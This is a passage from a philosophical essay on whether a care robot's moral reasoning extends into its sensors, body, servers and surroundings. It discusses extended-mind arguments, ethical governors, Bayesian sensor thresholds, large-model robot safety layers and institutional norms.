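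That is a fair description of a networked robot. If it sends every hard question to a language model in a data centre and acts on the answer, the model meets the first three conditions. Any database whose contents the model looks up and accepts could then meet them too. Smart discusses this "network-extended cognitive bloat" as a problem for people online, but people at least have some habit of doubting what they read. Restoring the fourth condition would stop the growth, but it would also exclude the robot's own memory. Rupert warns that if we treat two things as one system whenever the relation between them matters, we may get many short-lived systems, or a single system containing everything. In the care home, for example, a new system might form each time the robot passed a sensor.

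A better reply is to consider one decision at a time. The parity principle is about what happens "as we confront some task", and Clark's later wording adds that the outside thing is part of the process "for that time". So we can ask which things did some of the reasoning about this bathroom door, and ignore the rest of the Internet. Heersmink accepts the consequence that an artefact has cognitive status only while someone is using it. Clark and Chalmers can't accept this for Otto, because they hold that his belief is in the notebook before he opens it. We lose little by accepting it for the robot, since it hardly matters whether the robot believes the house rule overnight.

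Heersmink also replaces the yes-or-no conditions with degrees of integration. He looks at:

- how much information passes between person and artefact, and in which directions;
- how accessible the artefact is;
- how long the connection lasts;
- how much the person trusts it;
- how far they can use it without thinking about it;
- how easily they can interpret its information;
- how far it is personalised;
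- how much it has changed the way they think.

This scale can reverse our earlier verdicts. The house rule is easy to reach and fully trusted, but it is the same for every robot in the building, and information flows only from the rule to the robot. The floor sensor does better if the robot calls through the door and then checks whether the weight on the floor has shifted, because the robot is then using the sensor to test a guess. Which is more deeply integrated depends on how we weight the dimensions, which the list doesn't specify. Some dimensions also fit robots poorly. A blind man can use his cane without thinking about it, but it is unclear what the equivalent would be for a robot.

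Wachowski's 2018 commentary on Heersmink raises a more basic problem. We can grade how well an artefact is integrated only if there is a thinker, such as Otto, for it to be integrated with. A ship's navigation team has no "genuinely" cognitive core to which its charts and instruments are attached, so Wachowski thinks it is meaningless to ask how integrated they are. He would treat the team as a mechanism, a set of organised parts that performs a function by interacting. The parts can be far apart and might coordinate only once. This account suits a robot's decision that depends on a warning another robot gave an hour earlier.

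We still need a boundary, since the electricity supply also contributes to nearly everything that happens in the home. *Toward a Mechanistic Account of Extended Cognition* describes attempts to find one, including Kaplan's proposal to use a theory of what makes something a component of a mechanism. But Wachowski follows Hutchins, who says the boundary depends on the scale of the system we choose to study. The nurse is outside the system if we study only the robot, but she is a component if we study the whole night shift. The truth of claim (b), that outside things are parts of the robot's moral reasoning, would then depend on the scale we choose.

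### A machine without a skin

Clark and Chalmers were arguing against a boundary that almost everyone took for granted, but a robot's casing has never been taken for granted in that way. The planning software may run in a data centre in another town, on computers that also serve other robots, so most of what we would call the robot's own reasoning may already happen outside its casing. If that is what "outside" means, (b) is easy to satisfy and not very interesting.

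Portability gives a more useful boundary. Clark and Chalmers consider the objection that real thinking must be portable, a set of abilities we can bring to any task anywhere. They grant it some merit but reply that a reliable connection is what counts. If the care robot moves to another home, its remote planning software still works there, but the old floor sensor and the nurse stay behind. On this version, (b) means that part of the robot's moral reasoning belongs to a place, which is worth knowing before anyone moves the robot.

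Smart uses control to decide what counts as part of a machine's thinking. He argues that people can be part of it, just as Otto's notebook can be part of Otto's thinking. His example is Galaxy Zoo, a website where volunteers classify galaxies from photographs. If image-recognition software classified the galaxies instead, we would count the software's work as part of the machine's processing. The volunteers did the same job, so Smart thinks they were part of the processing too. He adapts the parity principle to machines by asking whether we would call a process thinking if it happened in a person's head. He warns that this test may not work for processes very unlike anything a brain does.

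Smart counts a person as part of machine thinking only if (i) the process is one we accept as cognitive, (ii) both people and technology carry it out, and (iii) the machine controls and coordinates it. The third requirement gives the machine the central role that Clark gives to a human being in every extended mind. Smart admits that this requirement may be the most problematic of the three, but without it we couldn't tell whether a nurse was extending a robot or the robot was extending the nurse.

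This helps to explain the two scenes at the bathroom door. In the first, the robot controlled the process: it decided to call the nurse, asked about the hearing aid and used her answer to revise its norm. She can fairly be counted as part of its reasoning. When she heard "Not you!" and said that she would come herself, she took over, and it makes more sense to say that the robot, still listening at the door, was then helping her to reason. Even in the first scene, she differs from a volunteer sorting galaxies and is not much like a backup processor, because she could overrule the process. She could have refused to answer, or told the robot that it should not be in that corridor.

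Pellegrino and Garasic go further and leave people out altogether. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Having a mind is sufficient for responsibility.
2. Minds extend beyond brains into their surroundings.
3. There is no substantial difference between a thinking system made of brains and surroundings and one made entirely of AI systems and surroundings.
4. So AI systems can have minds, and can be responsible moral agents.

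They present this as conditional and assume the first premise without defending it. That premise looks doubtful, since young children have minds and, as the paper mentions, some authors hold that children are not fully responsible.

The third premise is the crucial one. They support it by asking why an object that does cognitive work alongside a brain couldn't do the same work in a system without one. But Otto's notebook works as memory because Otto reads it, and combining two notebooks without a reader would not produce a system that remembers. The claim that there can be a mind without a brain requires functionalism, the view that a state is mental because of the role it plays, not the material it is made of. Functionalism might allow a robot to have a mind, but it would do so even if all the robot's processing happened inside its casing, so extension adds nothing to the argument.

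In *Virtues, robots, and the enactive self*, Peeters rejects the functionalist starting point. He argues that an enactive account of the self explains better than an extended functionalist one how people can exercise practical wisdom in their dealings with technology. Enactivists usually tie thinking to a living body with needs of its own. If they are right, the care robot has no moral reasoning for the floor sensor to be part of. The nurse does reason morally, and we should ask whether working with the robot makes her wiser or more careless. That question is useful to the home, and functionalists can ask it too.

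### Does it matter morally?

Clark and Chalmers suggested that interfering with someone's surroundings might sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. Farina and Lavazza used this kind of idea to argue for the extended view. They proposed choosing between the embedded and extended views on moral grounds, since the facts don't settle the question, and considered the extended view more progressive and inclusive.

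Cassinadri (2022), in *Moral Reasons Not to Posit Extended Cognitive Systems*, argues that the extended view has moral implications only when combined with further assumptions, and that we can assess the moral problems without deciding whether an outside resource is part of someone's mind or only affects it. An embedded theorist can say just as firmly that stealing Otto's notebook is a terrible thing to do to him, because he can't manage without it. Someone who calls the theft an injury to Otto's mind still needs a moral premise about how bad such injuries are.

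Cassinadri's point is even clearer for the robot. Suppose an intruder secretly edits the house rule so that robots may enter bathrooms at any time. If (b) is true of the server, the intruder has altered the robot's moral reasoning. That would wrong the robot only if it had some claim to be left alone, which (b) doesn't establish. The intruder has wronged the residents even if the rule was merely an input.

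Claim (b) is about how a decision gets made, so it doesn't settle what the home owes the woman behind the door. It is defensible in some cases. The case is strongest for the rule on the server and weaker for a sensor that only reports a weight. For a nurse, it depends on who is running the conversation.

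## What do the body and the sensors contribute to a robot's ethical decisions?

A floor sensor that only measures weight does no moral reasoning, but its reading can still determine whether the care robot opens the bathroom door. Early designs for ethical robots help show how, because their designers put the ethics in a separate piece of software. This makes it fairly easy to tell what that software computed and what it had to get from elsewhere.

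### Arkin's ethical governor

Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, trace these designs back to an ethical governor for autonomous weapons, which the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at Georgia Tech described in 2009. The governor sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out. If the proposal is to use lethal force, the check goes like this:

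1. The robot's perception system puts each thing it detects into a class, such as combatant or non-combatant, with a degree of certainty.
2. An evidence generator turns these results into logical statements, such as "the robot has identified the target" and "the target is close to a cultural landmark".
3. A second process compares the statements with prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If both of those statements are true, for example, the robot may not fire.
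4. If no prohibition applies, the robot may fire only if a rule of engagement obliges it to.
5. If one does, the software looks for the weapon and firing position that will stop the target with the least collateral damage.

The robot doesn't apply the law until step 3, so even a perfect set of prohibitions would let it fire on a school bus that step 1 had classed as a troop carrier. Arkin's team called accurate identification "a major assumption of this research", and Dennis and Fisher point out that the test scenarios gave the governor the information it needed. The tests could therefore show that the governor applied its rules correctly to the facts it was given, but not that a robot in the field would have the facts.

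The design also took evidence from outside the robot. Its inputs included the Global Information Grid, the US military's data network, which was to help update the robot's certainty about a target, so a report from far away could change the robot's decision. If the certainty was still too low, the robot could act to raise it. The care robot could also use its wheels and loudspeaker to gather evidence, by rolling up to the bathroom door and calling the resident's name.

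Arkin later adapted the governor to health care. People with Parkinson's disease often lose control of their facial muscles, so a caregiver may miss signals that a face would normally give, and the relationship can suffer. Like the original, the new governor starts with perception. It monitors patient and caregiver for cues such as raised voices, then applies rules to choose a remark or gesture for the robot.

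### Simulating the consequences

A robot can also check an action by predicting its outcome. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *An architecture for ethical robots*, added an "ethical layer" to a humanoid robot's ordinary controller. The controller turns a goal (deliver a package to room 221) into tasks (open the door) and then into movements (raise the arm to the handle). Before the robot moves, the ethical layer simulates each candidate action, scores the predicted outcome, and can block the action or make the robot take a different one.

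In Dennis and Fisher's account, the robot scores each option with a weighted sum of how close any human would come to danger, how close the robot would come to danger, and how close the robot would be to its goal. It then chooses the option with the best score. In four experiments, a second humanoid robot played the part of the human, and the first robot kept it from harm.

The weights are the obviously ethical part, but the robot applies them to predictions, which depend on models of the robot, the human and the world. The human model in the experiments was very simple and treated people as moving like thrown objects. If a person had noticed the danger and was about to stop, the simulation would still show them walking into it, and the robot would rush to rescue someone who didn't need help.

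Vanderelst and Winfield concede that the ethical layer's work "could be distributed across" the rest of the controller. They also think that animals most likely use the same machinery for ethical decisions as for others. Their reasons for a separate layer are practical. Engineers can put the same layer on many robots, check behaviour just before it happens, inspect and perhaps formally verify the ethics on its own, change the rules to suit the setting, and keep a record for when something goes wrong. These are good reasons to build a separate layer, but they don't show where moral reasoning has to happen.

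### An arbiter and its sources

Simulation suits some moral considerations better than others. A robot can use it to predict that a door will swing into someone lying behind it, but not easily to predict that she would feel humiliated if a machine came in. Dennis and Fisher raise this objection about autonomy and about privacy in small groups, such as families and health workers, and conclude that a robot needs several ways of gathering evidence.

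They propose an *arbiter*, a set of explicit rules that makes decisions using reports from several "evidential reasoners", each of which covers one ethical feature of the robot's surroundings. In the care home, one might estimate the risk of injury, another might assess how private the situation is, and a third might track what the resident has said she wants. The arbiter's rules don't depend on how any of the reasoners works.

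Sometimes the robot would have to go and find the evidence. Dennis and Fisher imagine a home-support robot whose owner smokes. It might confirm that the owner knows the risks and then leave the owner alone.

An arbiter can only weigh the features that somebody has built a reasoner for. If nothing in the system detects embarrassment, a rule about embarrassment has no effect. There is also no agreed list of features. One robot in the survey had to consider both "readiness", which mostly meant its battery charge, and "good". A designer who decides what a robot can detect therefore makes some of its ethical decisions before anyone writes a rule.

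### One alarm or two

A calculation shows how much can depend on the sensors. Suppose the care robot's rule is to enter the bathroom if the probability of a fall exceeds 0.9. When this resident has been in there for an unusually long time, she has fallen in 10% of cases. The robot's microphone raises an alarm in 90% of falls, and in 5% of cases where there was no fall. After one alarm, Bayes' theorem gives:

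P(fall) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.135 ≈ 0.67

So the robot stays out. Now give the bathroom a floor sensor that is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently of the microphone. If it raises an alarm too:

P(fall) = (0.9² × 0.1) / (0.9² × 0.1 + 0.05² × 0.9) = 0.081 / 0.08325 ≈ 0.97

This time the robot goes in.

| Evidence | Probability of a fall | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
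| Long absence only | 0.10 | Stay out |
| Microphone alarm, no floor sensor installed | 0.67 | Stay out |
| Microphone alarm, floor sensor silent | 0.17 | Stay out |
| Both alarms | 0.97 | Enter |

Every row uses the same rule. Two robots with identical ethics software, each outside a bathroom where the same thing has happened, could do opposite things because only one bathroom has a floor sensor. This illustrates claim (a), that a robot's ethical behaviour depends on things outside it. It doesn't establish claim (b), that those things are parts of its reasoning, because the robot still does all the weighing.

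The assumption that the two sensors' false alarms are independent matters a great deal. A falling shelf of toiletries makes a thud and puts weight on a wide area of floor, so it could set off both sensors. If half of the microphone's false alarms also set off the floor sensor, two alarms give a probability of only 0.78 and the robot stays out. It enters only if the overlap is less than a fifth. To estimate the overlap, someone would have to find out what tends to fall over in bathrooms, because the ethics software doesn't contain that information.

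If the robot can only enter or do nothing, the threshold of 0.9 also implies that the home regards an unnecessary intrusion as nine times as bad as leaving a fallen woman on the floor. We doubt that any home would defend that. The threshold is more reasonable if the robot calls a nurse whenever it stays out after an alarm, because a woman who has fallen then waits only until the nurse arrives. The right threshold therefore depends on whether there is a nurse to call.

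More sensing isn't always better, either. A camera in the bathroom would probably outperform both sensors, but it would take away the privacy the rule protects.

### Robots run by large models

Designers have since handed much of this work to large models trained on text, images and video, and some of the rules are now written in ordinary language. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) presents ways to generate a robot's "constitution", a written set of principles, and to tailor it to a particular environment and amend it automatically. It also introduces ASIMOV, a set of tests of whether models understand what is safe to do. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), Google DeepMind's first report on its Gemini Robotics models, used ASIMOV to measure how often the models' yes-or-no safety judgments matched people's.

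These robots usually use more than one model. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), an *orchestrator* plans the task and an *action model* produces the movements. If the task is to pack a suitcase for London, the orchestrator looks up the weather and sends the action model an instruction to pack the rain jacket. The action model then generates the gripper's movements.

The current versions keep this division. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes the latest orchestrator as a "high-level brain", which developers reach through an online interface and can connect to any lower-level action model. DeepMind also offers a smaller action model that runs on the robot itself, for places where the network is slow or absent (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced another action model.

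The model card for the on-board model, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), recommends dividing safety as follows:

- a reasoning model handles "semantic safety", meaning whether an action is dangerous given what is going on;
- low-level controllers handle balance, force and planning movements that avoid collisions;
- the hardware has safety mechanisms of its own.

The on-board model outputs only movements. If a care home followed this advice, a model in a data centre might decide whether the robot should go into the bathroom, while a controller in the robot would determine how hard to push the door. The home would also have to do its own testing, because DeepMind evaluated the on-board model mainly on stationary two-armed robots, and the model card excludes the risks of mobile robots.

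A small model on the robot may miss dangers that a larger one would recognise, which is a good reason not to leave all the judgment to it. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) built a second version of ASIMOV from hospital injury reports. In one case, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth, and the model must identify the likely injury, how severe it could be and whether a proposed action would help. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the right kind of injury 92.3% of the time on average. GPT-5 mini, a smaller and faster model, scored 20% lower than GPT-5 on this and 19% lower on recognising severe risks. The even smaller GPT-5 nano scored 5% and 17% lower than GPT-5.

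The models were also better at recognising danger than at judging how an action would affect the risk. The best models scored only 74% on the second task.

These models date from September 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what the best models can do now, but the trade-off between speed and judgment is harder to get rid of. Jindal and colleagues found that every model did better with more time to think, which a robot about to hit someone doesn't have. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 identifies when a critical event happens in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, to within 0.96 seconds on average. In *CLIFT* (2026), a humanoid robot running DeepMind's on-board model plans 1.6 seconds of movement, carries it out and only then plans again, while a separate controller keeps it upright. Someone walking at normal speed covers about two metres in 1.6 seconds.

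ER 2 can stop a humanoid when a person comes near and let it resume only once the area is clear. But Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that its models' ability to stop for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". It also compares the layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes. When the slower layers miss something, the outcome depends on the robot's body.

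### An arm that gives way

Suppose the care robot's arm, with an effective mass of 4 kilograms, swings into the resident's hip at half a metre per second. The average force on her is *mv²*/2*d*, where *d* is the arm's stopping distance. If a hard shell stops within 2.5 millimetres, the force is 200 newtons, roughly the weight of a 20-kilogram sack. If soft padding and a springy joint give way by 2.5 centimetres, the force is 20 newtons. Engineers can also cap the motors' force. Jindal and colleagues drew on the standard ISO/TS 15066, which gives guidance on limiting power and force in robots that work alongside people.

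None of this requires the robot to recognise the resident or know that hurting her is bad. Is the arm then part of the robot's moral reasoning?

The parity principle suggests that the padding isn't part of the robot's moral reasoning. If a software routine did the same job by backing the arm off after any contact, we would call it collision control. A robot whose only ethics was of this kind would be one of Moor's implicit ethical agents. The padding also gives way in the same manner whether the arm has hit a hip or a door frame. Chrisley required a system's behaviour to differ in the right ways when circumstances differ, and here it sometimes should. If the resident slips while holding on to the arm, she needs it to be stiff. An arm with adjustable stiffness could both cushion a blow and support her weight, but any moral reasoning would be in whatever worked out which was needed. The soft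 arm is a very good safety feature, since it still works when the reasoning has gone wrong.

A robot's body affects what it should decide. If the resident may be lying behind the bathroom door, a robot with a strong, rigid arm could injure her by pushing it open. A robot that can only push gently is less likely to hurt her, so it could reasonably enter at a lower probability that she needs help. To make this decision well, a robot needs accurate information about its own body.

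Jindal and colleagues tested for such beliefs by giving models physical limits, such as 10 kilograms for an arm and 20 kilograms in total, and asking them to point to objects in a picture that they could safely handle. The models broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases and did worst on the shape and type of the gripper. If the robot in the bathroom correctly concluded that the resident needed lifting but wrongly concluded that it could lift her, it might do more harm than if it had stayed in the corridor.

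### Does moral judgment need a body?

Virtue ethics, the tradition that begins with Aristotle, gives the body a larger role. It focuses mainly on what makes someone a good person, and treats good actions as those a good person would take. Berberich and Diepold (2018) apply this to AI in *The Virtuous Machine*. They see moral behaviour as a property of the whole system, because virtue means using all of one's cognitive abilities well. They therefore doubt that anyone could develop an ethics module separately and add it to a finished machine.

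Aristotle also said that young people can't have practical wisdom, because it concerns particular situations, which people only get to know through experience. Berberich and Diepold conclude that designers should first build a machine that can form character traits, then put it somewhere it can acquire good ones. It would learn from people's reactions, from reflecting on what it had done, and from watching people who behave well. Arnold and Scheutz's worry about learning by observation applies to this last method.

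That is an argument against add-on modules, and it would apply equally to a program with no body. Florka's *Embodied AI and Artificial Moral Agency* addresses the body more directly through *moral sensitivity*, the practical skill of noticing which features of a situation matter morally, and how. For example, a good nurse notices, without following a list of rules, that a resident who says she is fine is gripping the edge of the sink. Florka suggests that a machine may have to interact physically with the world to acquire the concepts this skill depends on. If the skill also involves empathy, the machine may need bodily experiences like ours.

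The results on injury reports are evidence against the first suggestion. Models without bodies recognised the danger in more than 90% of the written cases. But a person had already noticed and written down important details, such as the pill in the child's mouth. In videos, where nobody had picked out the important detail, accuracy at recognising risks fell by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and by 40% for GPT-5. This looks like what Florka would predict. But Gemini 2.5 Pro also had no body, and its accuracy fell much less, so better training on video may be enough for a model to pick out such details without one.

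Even if physical practice is necessary, a robot may be able to rely on practice done by other robots. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports that one type of two-armed robot performed tasks for which the only training data came from another type of robot. Those tasks involved manual skills, but if trained attention can be transferred in the same way, a care robot could start work with habits that other machines had learned in other homes.

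The suggestion about empathy is harder to assess. A nurse who has never broken a hip can still tell that a resident is in agony, but the nurse has been in pain before, and none of the designs above gives a robot a similar experience. It is unclear what a robot would miss as a result. It might judge the bathroom case well from the sound and the pressure readings but still be bad at helping a frightened person up.

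### Testing more than the module

A body also changes what people need to check before they trust a robot. Küçükuncular (2026), in *Robots and AI are not one moral category*, argues that researchers are wrong to treat robot ethics as AI ethics, as if the body made no difference. Calling a system ethical could mean that it reasons well, that it behaves well in a particular setting, or that people have arranged proper oversight and accountability for it. A robot may reason well but still behave badly in a particular setting. Evaluators therefore need to check whether the robot is mechanically reliable, whether it can stop safely, and whether a person could override it in time.

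A robot's physical presence can cause harms that have little to do with how clever the robot is. Küçükuncular points out that robots influence people through position, closeness and touch, which can make it harder to refuse them. The resident can ignore a message on a screen asking whether she is all right, but a robot in the bathroom doorway is blocking her only way out. Standing there might have been wrong even if opening the door was right.

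Küçükuncular cites the extended mind thesis as a warning against looking for ethical competence only in an internal module, and wants evaluation to cover "sensors, actuation, bodies, spaces, and organisational incentives". This recommendation needs only claim (a), because an inspector can insist on testing the floor sensor without taking a view on whether the sensor is part of the reasoning.

Under the bathroom rule, whether the robot ever goes in depends on its sensors. With the microphone alone, the probability of a fall never gets above 0.67, and the threshold is 0.9, so the robot would never go in, even when a resident had fallen. With the floor sensor as well, it would go in after 81% of falls, and would intrude on about one in 400 of the residents who were just taking a long time. A test of the ethics software alone would miss this difference, because the software applies the threshold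 correctly every time.

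## Can moral rules be built into a robot's surroundings?

The care home could also change what its robot does by altering the building, without changing the software or adding a sensor. A raised sill across each bathroom doorway would keep a wheeled robot out, as would a boundary on the robot's map or a tag on the door frame that means "knock and wait". These all put the norm about closed bathrooms outside the robot, but each requires something different inside it.

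### Sills and speed bumps

The sociologist Bruno Latour made the speed bump a standard example of handing a moral task to an object. In *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, he considers a driver on a campus who ought to slow down for the students' sake. If the road has a speed bump, the driver will slow down to protect the car's suspension, even without caring about the students.

A speed bump still works only if the driver cares about the car. A robot would slow down only if its designers had given it some reason to avoid jolts, and a drone would fly straight over. Silva and Lima (2007), in *Institutional Robotics*, make a similar point about a wall between two buildings, which works as a ban on visiting the neighbours only while the robots can't climb it. If they learn to climb it, the group will also need a rule if it still wants the buildings kept separate. People may also abolish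 a border but leave its wall standing, and robots will go on driving around it.

With physical delegation, the robot therefore needs only a body that the obstacle can stop or a preference for avoiding damage. The drawback is that an obstacle blocks the robot in every situation. The sill keeps the robot out even when the resident has fallen, and she may have tripped on the sill itself.

### Zones, signs and roads

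A mapped no-go zone blocks the robot through software, as the sill does physically. Someone draws a boundary on the map, and the robot's route planner treats everything inside it as solid. The robot needs a planner that follows the map and a good estimate of its own position. If that estimate could be wrong by 30 centimetres, the planner has to widen the zone by that much on every side. Unlike with a sill, the home can attach conditions to the zone, such as closing a bathroom to robots only while someone is using it.

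In *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large*, the computer scientists Amit Chopra and Munindar Singh distinguish *regimentation*, which builds the permitted interactions into the machinery, from *regulation*, which states a norm and leaves each agent free to follow or break it. They think real systems need both. In their example of driverless cars, the manufacturer must install a device that disables a car after an hour's driving without a roadworthiness certificate, but the owner may override it by declaring an emergency. The care home could likewise close its bathrooms to the robot unless the robot declared that it suspected a fall, and could log each declaration for the manager.

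A sign, such as a printed code or a radio tag, works only if the robot can detect it, knows what it means and is disposed to comply. Robots that run on large models can often read the same paper notices as people, which makes special codes less necessary. But anyone can write such a notice, so the robot also needs a way to tell the manager's notice from a prank.

A smart road adds information that changes from minute to minute. One of Chopra and Singh's norms commits road authorities to giving car owners current information about directions and road conditions. The car must still work out how to act on that information, because a radio message that the light is green doesn't make it right to drive on when a child has run into the road.

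### Places that publish their norms

Okuyama, Bordini and da Rocha Costa (2008), in *A Distributed Normative Infrastructure for Situated Multi-Agent Organisations*, worked out how a place could publish norms to any agent that enters it. They were building simulations of societies, so their agents were software. A *normative object* is something like a poster asking for silence in a library, and a *normative place* is the area where its norm applies. Agents read the object through their ordinary senses. Besides the norm itself, it records:

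- its type, such as a warning or an obligation;
- who issued it;
- the source of the issuer's authority, such as a role or an organisation;
- the places where it applies.

A tag on the bathroom door could hold the house rule in this form, naming the manager as issuer and the home as the source of her authority. A prankster's notice would lack those credentials, so a robot that could check them could tell the two apart.

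Tying a norm to a place also makes it more concrete. "Be kind to the elderly" is hard to follow or check. On a bus it can become "give up your seat to the elderly", and at a crossing, "help the elderly across". The place can even determine an agent's role. For example, someone in a library counts as a user by default, but as staff if they have the right badge.

Much of the moral reasoning still happens in the agent, though. One of Okuyama and colleagues' sample programs never performs a prohibited action. Another carries out an obligation only if it comes from an organisation the agent trusts and no exemption applies. Prohibitions take priority over obligations in these programs, but a programmer can easily change the order. So the agent's code determines whom it trusts and which norm takes priority, which are two of the hardest questions for the care robot.

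The scheme also exempts an agent from considering a norm if the agent didn't perceive the object that carries it. An agent may break a posted norm because it missed the object, didn't understand the content, or understood it and decided not to comply, and the exemption applies to the first case. This is fair to a visitor who missed a sign, but it would leave a care robot with a dirty camera with no reason to stay out of bathrooms. The robot needs a built-in default for closed doors where it finds no rule, such as waiting and asking.

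### Institutions for robots

Silva and Lima go beyond signs and propose to control a group of robots through a network of institutions, which include organisations, roles, conventions, routines and some material objects. Institutions could use fines or loss of reputation to discourage violations. Robots could deliberately set up new institutions and could join or leave existing ones, though some might be compulsory. The other robots would treat a robot that had left every institution as merely part of the material world.

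Robots could instead develop conventions by interacting. Silva and Lima argue against relying on this alone, using simulations in which players repeatedly chose one of 16 colours without being able to communicate. When the reward depended only on how many players chose the same colour, the players quickly settled on one. In a second version, colour 16 was worth 16 times as much as colour 1.

A group can get stuck with a convention that is bad for everyone in it. Suppose each player's reward is the number of their chosen colour multiplied by the number of players who chose it, and 20 players have settled on colour 1. Each gets 20. A player who switches alone to colour 16 gets 16, so nobody switches, although each would get 320 if they all switched together. A deliberate rule could help the group switch.

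Roboticists have built parts of this scheme. Wasik, Martinoli and Lima (2017), in *An Institutional Robotics Approach to the Design of Socially Aware Multi-Robot Behaviors*, used institutions to make simulated robots keep formation and move considerately around people. Designers could replace the rules without changing a robot's core code. *Social-Aware Coordination of Multi-robot Systems Based on Institutions* reports a test of institutional control on 40 real robots that had to stay in wireless contact. These results concern coordination, and losing wireless contact is not a moral wrong.

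The robot must still do the hard work of matching an institution to its surroundings. *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (2018) describes an institution as linking abstract roles to obligations, prohibitions and permissions, all of which a robot must relate to its concrete surroundings. In the care home, it would have to identify who counts as a resident and which door counts as closed. According to *Institutional Robotics*, the Institute for Systems and Robotics' description of the Lisbon group's research, robots must also recognise the rules, signs and social roles that people recognise. But a robot can read every notice in a room and still misunderstand what is happening there, as in Arnold and Scheutz's problem of the child in the bar.

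### Can a whole arrangement be unethical?

If norms belong to a place or an organisation, we can ask whether the whole system is ethical as well as whether each robot is. Chopra and Singh illustrate this with Jean Valjean, the hero of *Les Misérables*, who steals bread to feed his sister's family. Stealing is wrong, but so is letting them starve. Chopra and Singh blame the society that left him without a decent option, and do not judge Valjean himself. They define a sociotechnical system as ethical at a particular time, and by a particular set of values, if its outcomes at that time match those values.

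To apply it, the stakeholders first say what they value. For driverless cars, the stakeholders include owners, passengers, the public, insurers, manufacturers and regulators, and their values might include safety, speed and privacy. They then agree on norms for each role, let the system run, compare the outcomes with their values, and revise the norms. This comparison can reveal problems that checking for violations would miss. For example, a manufacturer might listen to passengers' conversations to target advertisements, which could conflict with privacy without breaking any of the agreed norms.

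Accountability keeps this process going. For Chopra and Singh, someone is accountable if others can demand an explanation from them, whether or not they are to blame. They discuss a lender whose algorithm uses no racial criterion but turns down creditworthy black applicants. A regulator can call the lender to account, find that it broke no norm and wasn't negligent, and then change the norms so that lenders must monitor and report their outcomes. Paying a penalty doesn't remove the duty to explain. A nurse who gave a controlled drug without a prescription would still owe an explanation, even if his quick action saved the patient and earned him praise.

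This suits the care home well. If a woman lies on the bathroom floor for an hour while the robot follows every rule, the home has failed by its own standard of safety, and the manager should have to explain why and change the rules.

The definition has two weaknesses. First, it doesn't specify which values to use. A home designed to put quiet above everything else could be ethical by its own values while ignoring falls, and Chopra and Singh accept that two systems may each be ethical by their own values and unethical by the other's. Second, only outcomes count, so a home with a terrible bathroom rule could count as ethical until somebody fell.

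### Does the building do any of the thinking?

A robot that reads a tag and then decides for itself is like the engineer who consults a code of conduct. Its reasoning depends on the tag, which is claim (a), but this doesn't establish claim (b), that the tag is part of the reasoning.

The term *normware* helps separate the two. Sileno, Boer and van Engers (2018), in *The Role of Normware in Trustworthy and Explainable AI*, use it for computational artefacts that specify norms, and also for the whole "ecology" of components that guide a system's behaviour without being able to control it. They imagine software that plans fishing trips, is rewarded for more fish and less effort, and produces a plan to fish with bombs. A second component simulates the plan's longer-term effects, finds that it would destroy the fish's habitat, and adds a constraint, so the planner generates a new plan. Sileno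 and colleagues care about where a norm enters this cycle of decisions. The bathroom rule could play the same role whether it was stored on the server, in the door or in the robot's memory, so normware isn't necessarily outside the robot.

The idea of *infraethics* explains why good surroundings may matter even if they do no reasoning. Floridi (2012), in *Distributed Morality in an Information Society*, uses the term for expectations, attitudes and practices, such as trust and transparency, that can make good conduct easier without being good in themselves. He compares them to pipes, which can improve the flow of water but not its quality. A society of Nazi fanatics could have plenty of trust and openness among its members. Similarly, a network of tags and readers would carry an instruction to report residents who criticise the management as efficiently as the bathroom rule.

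The philosopher Shaun Gallagher makes the boldest claim. Gallagher, in *The socially extended mind*, argues that some institutions are literally parts of thinking. He calls them *mental institutions*, and his main example is the legal system. He imagines that Alexis has to judge whether someone's claim is legitimate:

1. In one version, she weighs the evidence by her own sense of fairness.
2. In another, experts specify which questions she may consider.
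3. In a third, they also give her the possible answers and the rules for choosing among them.

With each version, Alexis relies more on the legal system and does less of the reasoning herself. In Gallagher's view, her thinking extends into the institution even in the first version, because someone else collected the evidence and set the task.

Gallagher answers critics who say that institutions only influence thinking by citing a study of judges. Their favourable rulings fell from about 65% to nearly zero over a session, then returned to 65% after a food break. (Other researchers have disputed that hunger was the cause.) Gallagher says that hunger may affect a ruling, but the rules of evidence make it a legal judgment, and without them there would be no legal judgment.

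This isn't enough to support his claim. Moving a wooden piece is checkmate only because of the rules of chess, but the player still has to do all the thinking. Similarly, an institution can give a decision its status without helping anyone reach it. The third version of the Alexis case is better evidence because the rules replace steps she would otherwise have to take herself. The care home's procedure would replace some of the robot's steps in the same way if it listed what to check at a closed door and which answers justify going in.

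Gallagher also rejects the requirement that we must trust an outside resource without scrutiny for it to count as part of our thinking. Scrutiny is a kind of thinking, he says, so it can't be a reason to exclude the resource. If he is right, designers can have a robot double-check a posted rule without weakening the case that the rule is part of its reasoning. He counts an institution as part of the mind only while someone is actively engaged with it, so that the mind doesn't extend to everything. But he is writing about people, and he describes thinking as an embodied and emotional engagement with the world. The nurse who follows the home's procedure fits that description much better than the robot does.

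He warns that institutions can distort thinking too. Charities have learned that one child's story raises more money than statistics about millions, and they design their appeals accordingly. Similarly, a bathroom procedure that covers only injuries could lead both nurses and robots to overlook embarrassment.

### Whose rules apply on the pavement?

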